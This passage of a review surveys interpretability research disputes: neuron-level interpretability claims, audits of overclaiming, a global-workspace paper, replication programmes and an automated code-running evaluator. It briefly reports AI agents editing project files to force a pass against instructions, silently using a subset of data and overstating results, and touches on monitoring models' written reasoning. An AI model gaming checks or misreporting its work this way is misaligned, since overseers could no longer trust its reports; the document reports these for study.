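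Other researchers were less impressed, and *Media Monitor* gives three objections from MIT Technology Review's article. Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who had mocked sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in June, considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. The IBTimes UK subheading states his view more strongly, reporting him as saying that the claim stretches "readable" too far.

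Potts's description fits the claims about language models better than those about InceptionV1, where Cammarata ran experiments that could have counted against his claims. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A researcher might label most of a model's neurons correctly and still understand very little of what they compute together. Hilton's figure is no more precise than Cammarata's, because both depend on what counts as understanding.

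Cammarata partly agreed with his critics. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that nobody yet knew how much combinations of neurons matter. If such combinations carry important information, accurate labels for every individual neuron would miss it.

### The companion paper

Goodfire published its technical results on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata, a co-author, had said the companion paper would give more detail on Kimi K3, a much larger model, but the abstract describes results only for the Qwen model.

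In their first experiment, Tigges and colleagues set the model's weak activations to zero. At each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the experts that the router picks for a token, and removed the other 92.2%. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Labels fit a neuron's strong activations best, so if the model hardly needs the weak ones, researchers have a principled reason to ignore activations below a threshold. Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

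They call the effect of a 2.9% rise in loss "modest", but percentage changes in loss are hard to judge, as the earlier dispute over SAE reconstruction showed. If doubling the training compute lowered a model's loss by 3.5%, a 2.9% rise would undo most of that improvement.

In the second experiment, Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its activations into "modes", each with its own role. They found that the majority of neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. "The majority" is a weaker claim than 90%, though the two come from different models and different ways of counting. Defining a neuron by its role also changes the question, because a neuron that responds to texts with nothing obvious in common can count as having one function if the rest of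 the network uses it in the same way each time.

In the third set of experiments, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which other models then used. From the description alone, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. A description such as "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every American state, because few random passages mention any of them. A harder test would use passages that almost fit the description.

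When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could at most repair. The models also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the researchers tested the descriptions on new text, this is good evidence that they capture something that drives the neurons, but it doesn't rule out that other things drive them too.

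Tigges and colleagues make a more careful claim than the essay's title does. They describe neurons as "more interpretable than previously assumed", but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic and that their results do not mean "that every neuron means one thing".

### Twenty-three models

The 2.9% figure came from one model, so the next test was whether it held in others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting on LessWrong as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

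In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the larger model has about 36 times as many:

$$36 \times \frac{21.5\%}{37.9\%} \approx 20$$

The number also rose in the other dense families, though by less. The third column compares the nominal sizes of the smallest and largest models.

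| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Increase in size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A supporter of Cammarata can point out that in every model family, the number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the model. A larger model can leave more of its neurons idle on any one token, as one would expect if each neuron were more specialised. This also fits Cammarata's observation that several specific car neurons replaced one general one in InceptionV1 as the network grew.

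A sceptic can point out that explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma model would mean considering 286,000 neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels or work out by hand how the neurons interact. On this reading, scale makes individual neurons more selective but explanations longer. The same numbers support both readings because neurons can become more selective even as the work of explaining a prediction grows.

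The sceptic's figure probably overstates the work needed to explain one behaviour, because the neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text, whereas a circuit only has to account for one task. inneratom-ai credit researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The 2.9% budget is also stricter for better models. It allows a rise in loss of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. Some of the increase in neurons may therefore come from how the group set the limit.

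The test does weaken the companion paper's case for ignoring weak activations, at least in dense models. In the largest Gemma model, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A label that fits only the most extreme few per cent of a neuron's activations would leave most of those cases unexplained, although the weaker ones presumably matter less. This is relevant to Cammarata's 90% figure because Qwen3-32B is also a dense model.

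Goodfire's own figure also changes with the method of counting. Every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passes through a shared expert as well as those the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If it has 512 neurons, the share they kept was

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

which matches the figure that inneratom-ai report, compared with 7.8% without the shared expert. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. That is still a smaller share than the largest Gemma model needs.

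Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. If a router sends similar tokens to the same expert, each neuron in that expert receives only a narrow range of text and has little chance to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

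The post's title, "LLMs are not already clean", also overclaims. The group measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether each neuron has one meaning, and they say in the text that they define "clean" by sparsity. A model could need a million neurons for each token even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The group asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire, but the post has no comments.

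### Inputs, outputs and the residual stream

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, looked at how neurons affect the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model name two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two functions if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output, which is to add "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

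Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, but it differs from his 90% result, since many neurons that look polysemantic by their inputs would pass this test. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. That agrees with both readings of the Gemma numbers, because the individual neurons are readable and there are many of them.

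In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they did better than keyword searches. SAE features had also come out behind in an earlier, similar comparison. Neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also require no second network, so using them takes less compute than using an SAE.

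Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She presents this as her current belief, based largely on theory and toy models. If she is right, the claim would be correct about MLP neurons, but the title "neural networks are already clean" would be too broad.

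Nobody has yet published an independent test of the 90% figure. inneratom-ai plan to run one by labeling neurons and counting how many functions each has. The result will depend on their thresholds and the texts they use, since a label that fits one collection of texts may not fit another, as with the neurons in BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and listed kinds that would make a harder test, including jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt.

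## Audits of how papers word their claims

Most of the claims discussed so far attracted critics partly because they were prominent, so disputes about them can't show how common overclaiming is in ordinary interpretability papers. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this. One compared the strength of papers' wording with the strength of their methods, and the other checked whether papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims.

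### 186 claims on the causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues, who had set out the three strengths of claim, ran a pilot study of how often papers confuse them. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, dated 2021 to 2026, and graded each claim twice on Pearl's ladder, once for what the method could establish and once for what the sentence asserted.

| Rung | Example of a method | Example of a claim |
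|---|---|---|
| 1, association | Training a probe | "Sentiment information is linearly decodable from layer 6" |
| 2, intervention | Activation patching | "Ablating these heads degrades performance" |
| 3, counterfactual | Causal scrubbing | "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace" |

The gap between wording and evidence is

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

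If researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" grammar, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. If they patch some attention heads and call them "the circuit", the gap is 3 − 2 = 1, because "the" implies there is only one.

Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, which was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% and 52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The average rate of gaps was 64% in papers that looked for circuits and 35% in applied papers, which tend to report how well a system performs rather than how it works.

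A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and graded the claims under human supervision, following a written codebook. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5, grade all the claims independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the strength of the methods and 0.56 for the strength of the wording, which was below the 0.6 standard they had set in advance.

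The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large). Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims when given a single fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues describe 47% to 54% as the "robust conclusion", but that range reflects only whether conventional phrases such as "the circuit" count as overstatements, and it is much narrower than the disagreement between annotators.

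The codebook's rules also tend to raise the figure. They grade "may encode" as strictly as "encodes" because a hurried reader might miss the hedge. They also put "encodes" on the top rung, although the author checklist in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. By the checklist's standard, a probe would be enough evidence for "encodes", and the typical two-rung gap would disappear.

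Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods rather than sampling at random or in proportion to the field. Their 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63% accounts for variation among papers like these but not for bias in how the team chose them. They keep the list of papers private to avoid singling out authors, so outsiders cannot easily check individual grades.

The auditors warn against citing the pilot's result as evidence that findings in the field are unreliable. Several groups have replicated the findings of one paper used to calibrate the grading, even though it described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. The pilot gives stronger evidence that strong wording is common in interpretability than it does for any particular percentage.

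### Validation is not identification

In an audit published in May 2026, Lin and Liu looked for missing assumptions rather than overstated claims. A causal conclusion follows from an experiment only under certain conditions, which they call identification assumptions. They sum up their objection as "validation is not identification", arguing that researchers often report a good score in place of these assumptions.

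In a toy network built by Makelov and colleagues, two patches changed the output equally, although one worked only through a route the network normally doesn't use. Both patches succeed by this score, so we can't tell from the score which direction the network uses unless we also assume that the patch opened no such route.

For the first part of the audit, one person read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so with some caveats. The two that clearly separated them were written to show how such scores can fail.

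Some of the criticism is unfair. Lin and Liu record no test in the GPT-2 circuit paper that could have counted against its assumptions. But they list the completeness of a circuit as one of those assumptions, and Wang and colleagues tested it and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu also complain that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" Makelov and colleagues' concern about unused routes, but that concern was published only after the circuit paper.

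For the second part, two people independently coded 30 papers. Lin and Liu counted 19 that substituted validation for identification when they settled disagreements between the coders by taking the more lenient judgement, and 26 when they took the harsher one.

Agreement was worst on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, because the coders differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counted. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was therefore

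$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

Lin and Liu write that this ambiguity "strengthens rather than weakens" their case, since clear statements would have been easy to recognise. But their case would also have been stronger if the coders had agreed that the papers disclosed nothing, so the level of agreement did little to test it.

Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers, a count that didn't depend on the coding rules. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom shows what sections a paper has. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they didn't use full texts, yet present "0/30" as their firmest result. The ten papers that somebody read in full are better evidence that papers lack such a section.

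### What reviewers' scores reveal

Many of the papers in both audits had passed peer review, so reviewers had not removed all the strong wording. The audits did not compare these papers with their original submissions, so they can't show how much reviewers removed.

A public spreadsheet by Alice Rigg gives some idea of how reviewers judge such work. Rigg skimmed the titles of about 4,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, searching for words such as "mechanistic" and "sparse", and listed the papers that looked interesting along with their reviewers' scores. ICLR reviewers score papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it.

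Of the first 86 scored papers that Rigg counts as interpretability, 62 received scores both above and below that threshold. Another 22 received only scores below it, and two only scores above it. One paper on integrated gradients received scores of 1, 1, 8 and 1. Reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper was good enough, but each score combines the strength of the evidence with novelty, clarity and importance.

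Review scores aren't enough to tell whether reviewers noticed overstated wording. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* both make strong claims about mechanism in their titles, but the first scored 6, 8, 8 and 8 and the second scored 3, 3, 5 and 3. The reviewers may have found only the first claim well supported, or they may have ignored the titles.

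Changes between versions are more informative. Rigg lists the paper on group multiplication by Wilson Wu and colleagues as *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, with scores of 5, 6 and 8. Its later title begins more modestly with "Towards a unified and verified understanding", but the scores don't show whether a reviewer suggested the change. The GPT-2 circuit paper is a clearer case because ICLR's programme chairs asked its authors to reword any overclaims. One could estimate how often papers tone down their claims during review by grading the submitted and final abstracts of many ICLR papers with a codebook like the one in the pilot.

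### The "workspace" paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compares part of a language model to conscious access in people. In July 2026, Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a machine-learning researcher, accepted the paper's experiments but objected to its vocabulary of consciousness, a kind of wording that neither audit measures.

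According to global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5.

They began with the fact that people can usually put a conscious thought into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t affects the final hidden states at that token and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

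$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The researchers multiply a hidden state by this matrix, then use the model's output weights to turn the result into a ranked list of words. The J-space consists of the states one can build from a few of these word directions.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the J-space did more than support speech. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became "6".

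Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar test with a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the most active J-space contents left the model fluent but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

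The researchers tested whether the J-space was special by splitting the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts instead. The definition of the J-space partly guarantees this result, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. It is less obvious that the same directions should matter for unspoken steps of reasoning.

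Gurnee and colleagues justify their terms with a distinction from philosophy. Access consciousness means that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action, while phenomenal consciousness means having experiences. They claim to have found functions associated with access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness. They also used the theory to decide what to test, selecting representations that the model could verbalise and then looking for four other properties that the theory associates with conscious access.

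They also say where the comparison fails. A transformer has no obviously separate specialised processors, and it passes information forward through its layers, while the brain circulates it in loops. The paper concludes that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but "only some of its architectural properties". The title omits this qualification and says that the representations "form" a global workspace.

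One objection to the word "conscious" is that most readers know it in its everyday sense and will take it to imply feelings, however it is defined. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, agrees that the result resembles access consciousness but says that calling this part of the model "conscious" would be "getting ahead of ourselves". The results could be described without the word, by saying that a small set of word-related directions carries information that the model can report and needs for multi-step reasoning. This would lose the link to neuroscience, but keeping the term "workspace" could preserve most of it.

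Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, go further than the original paper. They hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace.

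They also made specific criticisms of a draft, including that it had not shown "ignition" in Claude. Ignition is the sudden switch to an all-or-nothing state through which information enters the workspace in the brain. The Anthropic team then added an experiment in which the early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation. Outside review therefore improved the evidence, although Anthropic chose the reviewers and these two had a stake in the theory's success.

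Eleos AI Research studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Its researchers and a colleague called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability had yet found. But they remained very uncertain whether the models have experiences, and were unsure about some of the evidence for a functional workspace.

Anthropic's summary states twice that the experiments don't settle whether Claude feels anything. Elsewhere it uses freer language, describing a word as "on its mind" and titling a section "Claude thinks in its J-space". In one experiment, researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence, and the forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and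 30% before the model's post-training as an assistant.

Gurnee and colleagues "tentatively" interpret these words as a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking, but note that the instruction itself might produce them even if the model follows it. In its summary, Anthropic omits that alternative and writes that it is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". Dehaene and Naccache, who had proposed testing for error monitoring, write that the words appear after the model fails to comply, and cite them as similar to what they had in mind.

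## Replication programmes and proposals to change reviewing

The auditors compared papers' wording with their methods but did not rerun any experiments. A reproduction by four students and a colleague at the University of Amsterdam shows how much a rerun can add.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, revisited a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues about what a language model does when a prompt contradicts something the model knows. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", for example, the model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Ortu and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B hold the true answer at the position of the subject ("iPhone") and the false one where it appears in the prompt. They also reported that attention matters more than the MLPs, and that a few attention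 heads largely decide the outcome. In GPT-2 small, they raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50% by multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five.

Before Dotsinski and colleagues could repeat the experiment by Ortu and colleagues, they had to fix its code, which was scattered over several branches and contained errors. Ortu and colleagues had said that they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly when nothing contradicted the true answer, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After proper filtering, most of the findings held in both models, so the faulty data had not produced those findings.

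The claim about the subject's position was less well supported. In Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported it. In GPT-2 small it seemed to hold, but more than half of the prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and nearly all of those were about which company made a product. Names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer, so the model may have read some answers from the prompt instead of recalling them. The subject's position mattered much less for prompts about the arts, where the subject usually doesn't reveal the answer.

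The wording of the prompt also strongly affected GPT-2 small. The table shows the share of answers that were true, leaving out any that were neither the true answer nor the false one.

| Prompt | Unaltered model | With the two heads' attention increased |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Begins with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Ends with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") | 49.8% | 94.0% |

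Asking a question worked about as well as altering the heads, probably because the model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the question set contained only questions the model could answer correctly without the false statement. The 94% also excludes more than 1,300 prompts to which the altered model gave some third answer, and when those are counted, the model was right 64% of the time.

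Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads with a comparable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Their best attempts raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They don't know whether the computation is spread over more heads in Llama or whether the method for finding the heads fails on that model.

### What it means for a mechanism to generalise

When researchers try to replicate a finding on another model, it can be unclear what they should look for. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 7 of layer 10 to do the same job in two models. Trott lists five properties of a part that might carry over: its function, its rough position in the network, the stage of training at which it appears, its connections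 to other parts, and the region of weight space it occupies. Only a shared function is necessary for calling two mechanisms the same, but the other properties can strengthen the case.

Trott tested position and timing on a very simple kind of head, which attends to the previous token. A head's score on a text is the share of attention that each token gives to the one before it, averaged over all tokens except the first. Trott calculated this score at 16 stages of training for Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random starting points for each size.

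These heads emerged at a very similar point in training in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and slightly earlier in the larger models. But among the smallest models, which differed only in their random starting point, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

The experiment measures where heads attend, not what effect they have, so it doesn't test the one property Trott considers essential. The models are also as similar as different models can be, and Trott presents the test as a minimum that any theory of generalisation should pass. Even so, the experiment suggests that the two heads in GPT-2 small were always unlikely to have counterparts in the same place in other models. It is more serious that no small set of heads in Llama seemed to have the same function.

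### Second Look Research

Most replications in the field are one-off efforts, like the study of weight-sparse circuits. Second Look Research tries to organise them. Lan and colleagues say it aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

Its contact, who posts on LessWrong as zroe1, had complained there about safety papers that failed to replicate and invited others to help check more of them (*zroe1's Shortform*). One reader objected that the complaint named no papers. Another offered to help fund a good replication effort but worried about confusing results that are real but fragile, because they depend on details the paper doesn't mention, with results that are misleading or false. A failed replication looks the same in both cases until somebody finds the cause, as the collapse of ROME's edits showed.

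*Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertised a Second Look fellowship for summer 2026 and a post for a full-time cofounder of Second Look. Second Look's fellows replicated several influential AI safety papers. They found incomplete code, code whose settings differed from those reported in the papers, and papers with no public code.

The team found some of its most interesting results by repeating old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's findings on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5. The team has also tracked how much models benefit from meaningless filler tokens, which roughly indicates how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. Both results concern models' behaviour, so they don't test claims about circuits or features.

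The next step is a pilot in which one part-time undergraduate reruns selected experiments whenever a major model comes out, costing up to about $5,000 per paper. Some experiments will be hard to repeat because new models' training data includes descriptions of them. A model trained on a well-known paper about AI deception may recognise the scenario and respond warily.

### An evaluator that runs the code

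Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to automate this kind of checking. Their system, MechEvalAgent, consists of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code, which receive a project's code and data as well as its written report. The agents fill in a checklist of passes and failures in three stages:

- **Coherence:** they check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the researchers followed their plan and justified their choices, and whether they reported uncertainty.
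- **Reproducibility:** they run the code, then repeat the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report. A separate agent compares the outcomes.
- **Generalisability:** they get up to three attempts to show that the finding holds for another model or new data.

Of 30 interpretability projects, over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures mostly describe research by AI, since an AI agent carried out 20 of the projects. Ten of those 20 were attempts to recreate known results, and ten were on open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were human-written repositories.

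The scoring is also severe. The system evaluated each project three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed every time. There are seven reproducibility checks. If the evaluator wrongly failed a check in just 5% of runs, and its mistakes were independent, the share of flawless projects that failed at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{\,7\times 3} \approx 66\%$$

One of the seven is about needlessly repeated code, which is bad style but doesn't make a result irreproducible. So the 90% figure is a poor estimate of how many findings are wrong.

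In one project, an AI agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO", and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its evaluations. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the stated plan and used all of them. The higher correlation still supports the conclusion, but the report misdescribed its evidence, and the human expert who checked the project noticed nothing wrong.

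Another AI agent, asked to recreate the indirect-object circuit, wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. They describe milder faults in human-written repositories. One repository lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open.

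Human experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, which supports their view that reading a paper isn't enough. However, the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

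### The dead salmon

A result can replicate and still be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several directions passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as if the untrained network had features for sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

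In 200 tests on pure noise, about ten correlations will pass a 5% threshold, but standard corrections remove such results, as the current version of the paper concedes. The probe is a harder problem because it can pick up on words such as "awful", and the tests of sparse autoencoders suggested that such words leave a recognisable trace even in a random network.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network, an extension of the baseline that researchers had used for saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. If T is the score, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of copies, the p-value is

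$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, a result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four copies match or beat the trained network.

Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of a trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. A third test used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representation of the words explained about 45% of the variance, and passing it through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some information about location, though far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

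A negative result here shows that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network computed the information, though the layer may still contain it. The choice of random copy also affects what the comparison measures. In the test on places, the copies kept the trained representations of words, so the comparison isolated what the later layers added.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to argue that every explanation of a network is an estimate, and that researchers should report it with its uncertainty, as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. They would first state which questions q an explanation e should answer, what kinds of explanation they are considering and how they measure error. The quality of the explanation is its average error over those questions:

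$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\big]$$

If several explanations have the same lowest error, the data can't identify the right one, and researchers should report them all.

For example, suppose a network has two nodes, A and B, that both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting the nodes outside it to zero. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Other interventions show that both are incomplete. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0. {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1, so only {A, B} predicts every result correctly. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which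 interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

The paper overstates its case when it calls this ambiguity the common root cause of the field's failures. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, and attributes its own BERT demonstration to two of the others, missing statistical corrections and measuring something different from what the claim is about. Its practical advice doesn't depend on that diagnosis. The advice overlaps with Lin and Liu's proposal that papers disclose their assumptions, but adds tests that a claim can fail. Several of these tests take little compute because they need no retraining and can reuse stored activations. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

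### Continuous reviewing

Reviewers usually finish with a paper before anyone has tried to replicate it. In their ACL 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform, alongside ordinary peer review, where people could keep examining a claim for as long as it matters. Researchers would post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and comments about individual graphs. Most of this work now has no obvious place to be published.

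From these discussions, the community would develop guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. In an invented example, auditors examine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study scores activation patching by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors recalculate the results as a gap between raw scores,

$$\Delta\ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{not urgent})$$

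and several supposedly important components turn out to have no effect, or the opposite one. A guideline to check this measure would help later auditors find the same fault quickly.

The platform would also record which claims rest on which others. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would lower its confidence in every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims. AI agents would trace the connections, and people would check their work. Such tracking could have helped with the indirect-object circuit, which other researchers used as ground truth while its faithfulness was in dispute. Numerical confidence scores would be less useful because they depend on weights someone has to choose, and Lan and colleagues intend them only as suggestions.

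They reply to five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A method that works needs no further checking. | Someone still has to define "works", and a benchmark may not resemble real use. |
| Standards stifle creativity. | Guidelines should set minimum requirements, and the community should drop arbitrary ones. |
| Some judgements are too hard to define. | Auditors can then record how uncertain a claim is. |
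| The field is too young. | Early drafts will expose disagreements, and organising the field will only get harder. |
| Methods change too quickly. | General approaches such as activation patching and steering will probably last. |

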